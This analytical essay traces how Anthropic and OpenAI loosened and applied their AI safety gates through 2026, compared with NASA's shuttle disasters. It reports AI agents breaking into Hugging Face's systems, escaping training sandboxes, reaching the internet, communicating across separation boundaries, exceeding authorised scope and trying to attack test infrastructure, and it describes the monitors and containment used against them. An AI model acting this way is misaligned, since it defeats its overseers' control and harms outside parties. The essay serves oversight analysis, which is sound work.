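In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to hold back further work if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards for it were ready. These gates did not cap training compute at a fixed number. By 2026, both companies had trained models that reached them. Over those three years, the companies revised their promises several times, usually giving themselves more freedom. In 2026 they also stopped or delayed work on several occasions, sometimes when no written rule required it.

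### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models that existed then. ASL-3 covered models that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, and required stricter security and controls on misuse. Anthropic would pause if its ability to build models got ahead of its ability to protect them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still summarised the original policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

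The first version also required Anthropic to check for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months regardless. Effective compute corrects one weakness of a plain FLOP count by treating a better algorithm as extra computing power. The three-month checks were meant to cover improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, which are hard to express in compute. At the recent growth rate of 5× a year, raw compute takes about ten months to quadruple. If better algorithms also tripled the value of each unit of compute every year, effective compute would quadruple in about six months.

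In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter schedule led to rushed testing, and a rushed test may well fail to bring out what a model can do. That is a reasonable argument for better tests, but a longer interval also lets more happen between them, especially if most progress comes from the later stages of training, as thezvi thinks it did at OpenAI. Six months is a long time by the standards of 2026, when OpenAI went from its first model with "High" cyber capabilities to its first "Critical" one in about seven months.

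Anthropic dropped another early commitment with less notice. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would always have the next level defined before moving past the current one. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it had not done so in the promised form when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic also pointed out that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to that level. The change appeared in a marked-up PDF linked from the company's version history page, but not in the page's main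 text.

The revision of 14 May 2025 is harder to defend. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which defines which attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The earlier wording included Anthropic's own employees, but the revised policy, version 2.2, left out sophisticated insiders, such as staff with ongoing access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which the standard applied.

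The old standard may have been unrealistic, because insiders with legitimate access are among the hardest thieves to stop, but that difficulty isn't evidence that the danger is small. The change also came just when the company needed to meet the standard. This can happen without bad faith, because people look hardest at a rule's wording when it is about to bind them, which is also when they gain most from reading it generously.

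The ASL-3 gate still had some effect. Obsolete quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying that the company's modelling suggested the model might help someone synthesise a dangerous virus. Anthropic released the model with the stricter protections. A gate can work without stopping a release, provided the protections are good enough and the company would have waited if they weren't.

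### The end of the pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause training. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old pledge as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. Transformer reported at the time that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An appendix to the policy sets out the commitments that depend on what competitors do.

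Version 3.0 replaces the trigger with a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, and provides for outside reviewers to examine the reports. It also separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from its own commitments. Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite to more than two years' experience of the old policy's benefits and shortcomings, and said it wanted its decisions to be more transparent and accountable. An executive gave TIME a less comfortable reason, in a remark quoted by Semafor, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

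This argument has some merit. If three companies are level and one stops, the other two can still cause the catastrophe, and the one that stopped loses its influence over how they build their models. A pledge made in 2023 in the hope that others would match it would then provide less safety than expected. But the argument is about what a pause would achieve. It is not evidence that Anthropic's models were less dangerous than the company had assumed, so loosening the limit for this reason is drift, even if the reasoning is sincere.

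In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI values the new reports for their transparency, although they rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself. The group worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequately replacing them. On balance, though, it would rather a company were honest about its constraints than left in place a promise it wasn't going to follow.

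That last judgement is easy to accept for outsiders who would otherwise plan around a false promise, but it is less reassuring about gates in general. Until February 2026, anyone reading Anthropic's policy would have expected the company to stop training if it reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic maintained that promise while it was easy to keep, and withdrew it before announcing any pause in training under it.

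Anthropic has amended the policy several times since, and not every change favoured the company. Version 3.2, of April 2026, strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company who help choose its board. It let the trustees request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic promised the trustees regular briefings. Earlier that month, Anthropic had updated its roadmap because it had met two of its goals, one of which was to launch a set of ambitious research projects. It replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves, though a company that sets its own goals can choose ones it expects to meet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still included the appendix on competitors.

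### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in several risk areas, including cybersecurity. OpenAI rated each model twice, once without its safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. If a model was heading for critical, the safeguards had to be ready by the time it got there, well before any release. OpenAI would then continue to make models more capable only if it could reasonably assure itself that doing so was safe. It also promised to repeat the tests each time effective compute doubled. An internal safety group made recommendations, the company's leaders decided, and the board could overrule them.

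OpenAI replaced this text in April 2025, keeping only the High and Critical levels and dropping the grade given with safeguards in place. Before release, a model at High now needed safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at Critical also needed them during development, and OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified which safeguards would meet the standard. Readers could compare grades under the 2023 version from one model to the next. The 2025 test depended on whether OpenAI's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient, and they could judge that differently each time without changing the framework.

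The new text also had a clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. The change could not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards would have to remain more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than they look, especially the public acknowledgment, because a company that quietly lowered its standards would be breaking its own rule. But the clause still lets the least careful developer influence how far others lower their standards. If every company allowed itself to follow a rival down while staying slightly more careful than that rival, standards across the industry could fall a long way.

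OpenAI's case for its first Critical model did not depend on this clause. On 7 August 2026 the company concluded that an unreleased model, later called GPT-6 Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September. The threshold had hardly changed since 2023. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

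OpenAI based the designation on demanding tests. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. When experts tested the model on a hardened browser, it built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running it. A company trying to avoid its own threshold could have stopped at the first benchmark and called the result inconclusive.

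OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks, along with tempting chances to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Sol tried to reach that infrastructure in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the post, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber capabilities.

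These are large improvements, but they measure something slightly different from what was in question at the gate. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, the model failed to refuse about one request in twelve, leaving other filters to catch it. The clean result on cheating is weaker evidence if the model could tell it was being tested. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card, the safety document published with the model, that such awareness limits what its alignment tests show. The card also describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is progress, but a more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves.

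OpenAI was rewriting the framework while applying it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that models were approaching or reaching thresholds in a document written mostly in 2023. During the same weeks, OpenAI worked out what a Critical model would require and continued some smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. Taken literally, the 2025 text called for all further development to stop until those requirements existed. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet designated the model Critical. By the time it did, the requirements were in place and it had restarted its largest training run.

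### What stopped in 2026, and what restarted it

The frameworks alone fit the worry about drift quite well, but the decisions in the second half of 2026 make the record more mixed.

| What the company held back | For how long | What it wanted to see before going on | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in summer 2026 | Hardened training environments and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
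| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Good behaviour in smaller runs, working safeguards, more evidence of alignment | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Repairs to containment, better monitoring and shutdown | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | A model that reliably stays within its authorised scope | OpenAI |
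| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Enough progress on safety and security | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to improve the next | 14 days per model | Nothing, as the wait simply ends | Anthropic |

The first two pauses followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on any task that could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It then examined the tasks one at a time and let each resume when it met the new controls. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results, for two weeks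 on the latest models intended for release.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring beyond the work it considered riskiest. A first set of detectors now examines the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to slower, more thorough checks. If an alert suggests that a model has breached an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Requiring people to stop when they are unsure reverses the usual pattern by which standards slip. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors, which is a lot for a company short of chips.

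OpenAI kept the largest run on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered evidence of alignment from smaller runs. It published no figure for how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the run ten days after announcing the hold, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. Outsiders could confirm that OpenAI had described the requirements but not that it had met them, and the company named no outside body with a say in the decision.

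In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company moved this work into offline environments and then had its strongest models attack them. These agents escaped from their sandboxes (sealed-off areas for running untrusted code), moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate across boundaries meant to separate them. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit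 while hiding from its monitors.

That assurance is carefully worded and leaves room for a difficult route, or for an easy one that the monitors would notice. Still, this is better evidence than an uneventful period would have been, because OpenAI looked for failures, found some, and could describe the repairs. It is less certain that the repairs worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings, three weeks after training resumed.

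Three days before the restart, OpenAI had argued for a stricter gate than the one it was using. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a complete argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats this as a distant goal because new and unexpected behaviour appears at each level of capability. If it adopts the idea, the burden of proof would shift to the people who want the run to continue.

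On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had praised its previous model, Astra, for staying within its scope. So the company applied a similar standard to two models in a row, passing the first and holding back the second, when it had strong commercial reasons to release both. This is the best evidence from OpenAI's conduct in 2026 that its tests could stop a release.

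The refusal concerned only release, however, and OpenAI had already trained the model. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the first model's system card, argues that this matters more than it used to. It infers that OpenAI ran 10,000 agents at once on a new model that had been in training for only a few days, which was too short a time to know whether the model was aligned. It concludes that pauses in training won't mean very much if successors take about a week to train. The inference may be wrong, but the concern is sound, because when training is quick, a gate before release comes too late to prevent risks inside the company.

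### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic also had incidents and pauses in the summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company temporarily stopped some training, suspended outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own tests of such models. Anthropic also made a larger decision, which it said had no trigger.

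On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as saying that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one prompted the delay. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay. It had also pushed back full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

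A developer that delays voluntarily is doing the opposite of one that returns to race pace at the first chance, but it is difficult to tell how much Anthropic gave up. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical reading of the announcement, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its work is good enough. It also notes that Anthropic had included the delay among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing in October. The critic takes this as a sign that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He doubts that Anthropic gave up much, since it released new models in both September and November, and he contrasts the delay with a less publicised decision to hold back a model called Mythos from February to June.

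After training a new frontier model, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to produce stronger successors. This is a trial of the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and the company decides which work counts. The exemption is sensible, but much safety research also makes models more useful, and a researcher with a deadline will be tempted to describe a borderline project as safety work.

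Fourteen days is also a short wait. The rule would permit up to 26 generations of models a year, compared with about six under a 60-day wait. METR, which agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If so, two weeks without AI help would delay progress by about a week, and Anthropic's staff can still use the previous model during the wait. The trial is useful for showing whether a company can apply such a rule, and Amodei has suggested that the wait may get longer.

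Critics who want more restraint were not satisfied. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that the essay is a step in the right direction, but that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't. He thinks that even the good practices Anthropic hopes rivals will copy are far from adequate, and that its pursuit of superintelligence encourages them to race.

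The delays are small next to the growth in training compute. Suppose a company's compute grows 5× a year and the company never makes up the days it pauses. OpenAI's two pauses in training add up to 25 days, which would reduce its growth for the year to about 4.5×. Anthropic's six weeks would reduce it to about 4.2×. Both figures are within Epoch AI's range for race pace, and the true effect is probably smaller, because the companies kept receiving chips during the pauses.

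### Evidence or pressure

The companies wrote their own gates and judged whether they had passed them. Outsiders gained some influence in 2026, through Anthropic's trustees and METR's reviews at both companies, but none of them could stop a run from restarting. OpenAI has at least made its procedure for changing the rules more visible. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has a chapter on how the company updates and approves the document, and another on who is responsible for managing risk. Obsolete had complained that Anthropic's 2025 revision was hard to notice. A published procedure makes such changes easier to notice, but OpenAI still makes them itself.

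The evidence was stronger for the decisions to restart training than for the changes to the frameworks. The companies loosened their frameworks mostly for practical or competitive reasons. Anthropic lengthened its evaluation interval partly because testing had improved, which is relevant to safety but doesn't show that the models were safer. It narrowed its security standard just before having to meet it, and the clauses about rivals respond to what other developers do. When OpenAI restarted training, it could point to specific faults it had repaired and to changes in how its models behaved. These steps therefore look more like justified relaxation, though OpenAI ran most of the tests and chose how much evidence to require.

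Some gates did stop a company from going ahead, at least for a time. The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, and another is the hold on OpenAI's largest run. Nobody can calculate a refusal rate from these cases, because companies choose which holds to announce and say little about ordinary decisions to continue. A hold that lasts a few weeks and ends once the company is satisfied is also closer to a delay than to a refusal. A short hold can still be the right outcome if a few weeks of work could fix the problem. That is probably true of a misconfigured server, but probably not of an unreliable alignment method.

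The limits also moved in both directions, which a pure ratchet would not do. Between October 2024 and February 2026, most of the changes loosened them. From April 2026, the companies added outside review, stricter containment and much wider monitoring, though most of OpenAI's additions came after its models had caused real trouble. Tightening a rule is easier in the weeks after an incident than in a quiet year. The harder test will be whether the companies keep these measures once what happened in July is less fresh, while monitoring still uses a fifth as much computing as the work it covers.

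Anthropic has not restored its promise to stop at a threshold. In a passage of the November essay that Lifland quotes, Amodei writes that the company would stop if it no longer believed it was possible to build AI safely. The 2023 policy had tied that decision to test results and to safeguards that someone could inspect.

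## The Space Shuttle: how repeated success made known faults acceptable

The AI companies have been running their gates for about three years. NASA ran one for the Space Shuttle for much longer, and its managers twice approved a flight on which all seven people aboard died. In January 1986, hot gas leaking from a rocket booster destroyed Challenger. In early 2003, a piece of insulating foam fatally damaged Columbia. Engineers had seen both faults on many earlier flights, and managers had come to accept them because most of the damage was slight and the shuttles kept returning safely.

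### The gate before each launch

NASA's gate was the flight readiness review. President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission to investigate the loss of Challenger, and its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes how the review worked. Contractors first certified in writing that their parts were ready. Project managers at NASA's field centres then reviewed the evidence, followed by the manager of the whole shuttle programme. About two weeks before launch, a senior official from headquarters chaired a final conference. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them.

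NASA often stopped launches. Managers postponed Challenger's last flight by a day because of crosswinds, and in 1985 they cancelled a mission already on the launch pad because its satellite had a fault. But before the Challenger accident, no manager grounded the shuttle because of damage to the booster seals. A gatekeeper's overall refusal rate can therefore seem adequate even if the gatekeeper never refuses because of one particular danger.

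### A seal that was never meant to burn

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. At each joint, two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed in the burning gas, and a layer of putty shielded the rings from the heat. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, so at first they accepted no erosion. NASA also intended the second ring to hold if the first failed.

A test in 1977 cast doubt on that backup. When engineers filled a booster case with water under high pressure, the joints bent open instead of closing. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Over the next 15 months he drafted two more memos, one of which warned of catastrophic failure. The Rogers Commission found no reply to those two memos. The first shuttle flew in April 1981, and the first erosion appeared on the second flight.

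| Date | What engineers learned about the seals | How the shuttle kept flying |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | Nobody raised it at the next flight's review |
| December 1982 | The second ring might not work as a backup | Headquarters waived the backup requirement in March 1983, days before a launch |
| February 1984 | Two joints had eroded on one flight | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
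| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot had passed the first ring in two joints between segments | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| June 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches | Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The laboratory tests supported some of this reasoning by showing that a damaged ring could still seal, and later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches. Accepting a little erosion might have been justified relaxation if engineers had also understood what caused it and what limited it, but they didn't. The ring that lost 0.171 inches had gone well past the supposed maximum. Mulloy replied that the calculation assumed a ring that sealed, and this one had not. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, told him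 that the failure should also have made him doubt the same analysis for the other joints.

One of NASA's safety checks made the damage more common. Before launch, technicians forced air between the two rings to check that they sealed. At low pressure the putty could hide a bad ring, so NASA raised the pressure. The stronger blast made holes in the putty that later let jets of hot gas through. As the test pressure in the nozzle joint rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Engineers at both organisations knew this and accepted it because the check was more reliable at high pressure.

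At least 14 of the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last had O-ring damage or signs of heating. On seven of them, the damage or heating was in the joints between booster segments, where the fatal leak later occurred. NASA could not inspect the boosters from one other flight because they were lost at sea.

Very little of this reached the people at the top of the review. In February 1985, Thiokol gave Marshall's shuttle managers an 18-page analysis of the seals that included a warning about cold weather. Nine days later, participants in the final conference saw a single chart that did not mention temperature. Senior managers also didn't know about the launch constraint or the six waivers. In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system even though nobody had fixed it. When the commission asked the engineer who had written the request why, he answered, "Because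 I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the request, but staff mistakenly marked the problem closed five days before Challenger flew.

### The night before the launch

The seals on Challenger's last flight were at 31°F. The coldest seals on any earlier launch had been at 53°F, and that flight had produced some of the worst damage. Cold rubber is slow to spring back. When Thiokol squeezed an O-ring at 75°F and then pulled the metal away, the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. In a real booster, engineers could count on the second ring to seal only in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

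On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers told Marshall by telephone that NASA should not launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, was certain that cold made the leaks worse but could not say by how much. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its objection. Lund later told the commission that Thiokol, which normally had to prove it was ready to fly, had tried that night to prove that the motor would fail.

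Looking at every flight would have helped the engineers. The participants compared temperatures only for flights that had damage, and saw no pattern. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage in the joints between segments on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. NASA's move to a higher pressure when checking those joints does not explain the difference. Of the fifteen flights since that change, six had damage there. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that those six would include all four of the coldest flights would be about 1 in 90. The numbers are small and the cut-off was chosen in hindsight, but Boisjoly could have shown them to the managers, although nobody could have used them to predict what would happen at 31°F.

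The schedule left little time for such work. NASA had once hoped to launch a shuttle every week. It flew nine missions in 1985, scheduled 15 for 1986 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. It held the formal readiness review for Challenger while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors found new erosion in that shuttle's boosters, too late to be considered in the review. The commission looked for outside pressure to launch Challenger on the day of the accident and found none, but the pressure to increase the flight rate came from NASA's own plans.

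### Two estimates of the same risk

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. In his appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he writes that the answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

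A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that mature designs and careful inspection might bring a solid-fuel rocket's risk below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle's 24 safe flights could not show whether its risk was closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, because even at 1 in 100 there was a 79% chance that all 24 would be safe. Passing five gates is weak evidence about the sixth for the same reason. NASA lost two shuttles in the 113 flights up to and including Columbia's last, or about one in 57.

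Some engineers, like the managers, were optimistic. Engineers at the company that made the shuttle's main engines put the risk of engine failure at 1 in 10,000, while Marshall's engineers put it at 1 in 300. The manufacturer's engineers presumably knew the engines best, but they also had the most reason to think well of them.

Feynman found that NASA had relaxed its standards for the engines as well. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as NASA wanted to certify. Aviation regulators counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. After some blades cracked at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which removed the twofold margin. Officials then argued that only a broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Because technicians could look for cracks between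 flights and replace the blades, officials could treat cracks as a maintenance problem rather than a safety problem.

### Columbia and the falling foam

After Challenger, the next 87 shuttle flights returned safely. During those years, managers reclassified another recurring fault, damage from insulating foam, as a maintenance issue. The foam covered the large fuel tank attached to the shuttle at launch, and pieces often broke off and hit the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Columbia* reports foam damage on 79 of 113 flights.

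The shuttle's design requirements did not allow for this loss of foam. But technicians could repair the damage after landing, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes how managers came to treat foam as a "turnaround" problem, work to finish before the next flight. Managers were then judging the damage after landing, when the crew was already safe, and each successful repair seemed to confirm that they had classified the problem correctly.

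They had little other evidence for it. Even after the accident, NASA did not fully understand why foam came off, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, and it had no qualified way to inspect the foam on a finished tank without damaging it. So nobody could predict how large the next piece would be or where it would hit.

In October 2002, on flight STS-112, a large piece of foam came off near the struts that joined the orbiter to the tank. Managers decided to keep flying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board links that decision to NASA's wish to deliver Node 2, a part of the International Space Station, on time. Grounding the shuttle to fix the foam would have put the delivery date at risk. That date had nothing to do with whether foam was dangerous, so this was drift. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle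 disaster* reports that Linda Ham, a top shuttle manager, privately criticised the rationale for continuing to fly in an email before Columbia broke up.

On Columbia's last flight, foam from the same part of the tank came off 81.7 seconds after launch and broke open the front edge of the left wing. NASA told the crew about the strike but said it was no cause for concern. On 1 February 2003, during the return to Earth, hot gas entered the wing and the shuttle broke apart.

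### Did people follow the rules or override the engineers?

Historians disagree about why NASA accepted these risks. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, but neither fixed them promptly nor told senior officials. On this view, the Challenger accident was predictable, and managers could have prevented it by heeding the engineers.

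Vaughan, by contrast, found that people followed NASA's procedures while knowledge stayed scattered among separate groups. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* quotes her description of the agency's culture, which combined rule-following and deference to hierarchy with pressure to produce.

Much of the testimony supports her. Even Boisjoly, who fought hardest to stop the launch, said he had been comfortable flying within the range of past experience. Thiokol's engineers supplied the calculations that made erosion acceptable, and as late as August 1985 the company and Marshall jointly told headquarters that it was safe to continue. For most of four years, most of Thiokol's engineers agreed with managers, who therefore did not need to override them.

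Other evidence is harder to reconcile with conformity. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme manager, and Marshall didn't. Its staff also failed to enter the first erosion in the system they used to track other faults. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's managers reversed an engineering recommendation. The two explanations probably fit different periods, with engineers and managers both accepting the erosion for years before the managers overrode the engineers that night. The engineers were by then arguing against a case for flying that they had helped to build.

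Columbia does less to settle the dispute over Vaughan's theory than it might seem to, because the official report's endorsement of the theory is not independent support. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she largely wrote the report's chapter comparing the two accidents. The facts about foam do support her theory independently.

The two explanations suggest different precautions for a gatekeeper. If managers overrode the experts, the gatekeeper should hear from the experts directly, and no single manager should be able to block a warning. On the night before Challenger's launch, Mulloy's superior decided not to pass Thiokol's concern to the programme manager. But if the experts had come to accept the fault themselves, a gatekeeper who spoke to them directly would have heard the same reassurance for most of those four years. The gatekeeper would then need people who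 took no part in the earlier approvals, and would have to judge each result against the original standard.

Feynman found one group at NASA that worked in this way. An independent team checked the shuttle's flight software, treating the programmers as adversaries and any error as serious. He saw no sign that standards were slipping there, although the software group worked on the same programme and faced constant requests for changes. Schedule pressure alone therefore doesn't make drift inevitable. But managers had begun to suggest cutting the tests because the software's record was so good.

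### What NASA changed

NASA redesigned the booster joint after Challenger, and no booster seal destroyed another shuttle. NASA also planned to fly less often. The Rogers Commission had called for a flight rate that matched NASA's resources, and NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* describes steps to reduce the demand for shuttle launches. An assessment published by the National Academies put the sustainable rate with three orbiters at eight to ten flights a year, less than half the old target.

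The organisational changes did not last as well. In 1986 the Rogers Commission was surprised to find that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference, and that the team in charge of the countdown did not include one. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety staff were again silent and that people throughout the organisation tolerated foam loss without enough engineering justification. Schedule pressure also continued despite a lower flight rate, because the space station had deadlines to meet.

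The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a stronger remedy, an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's engineering standards and decide on every waiver. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint. NASA set up such an authority in 2005 but reorganised it within about a year, moving much of it into the field centres. It still has that structure, and is less independent of the projects than the board wanted.

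The first flight after Columbia, in 2005, also shed a large piece of foam. Although the crew came home safely, NASA stopped flying and redesigned part of the tank, as BTW Media recounts. After STS-112, it had faced a similar choice and kept flying. The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew, and retired in 2011. That is encouraging but weak evidence that NASA had fixed its gate, because even at the old rate of one loss in 57 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would be about two in three.

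### How far the comparison with AI goes

Engineers could measure O-ring erosion in thousandths of an inch and compare it with a design that allowed none. AI developers have no equally precise specification of how a model should behave, so a gatekeeper may not notice when the standard has changed. Developers can more easily compare a model with its predecessor, as OpenAI did when it reported that GPT-6 Astra misbehaved less than the previous model. The improvement may be real, but NASA's managers made a similar comparison when they judged new damage against damage they had already accepted.

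NASA flew the same shuttle design repeatedly, whereas each step in AI training produces a new system. This could make drift less likely, because a new model needs new tests and has no track record to reassure anyone. But the same kinds of misbehaviour can recur across models, and a gatekeeper can get used to them just as NASA got used to erosion and foam.

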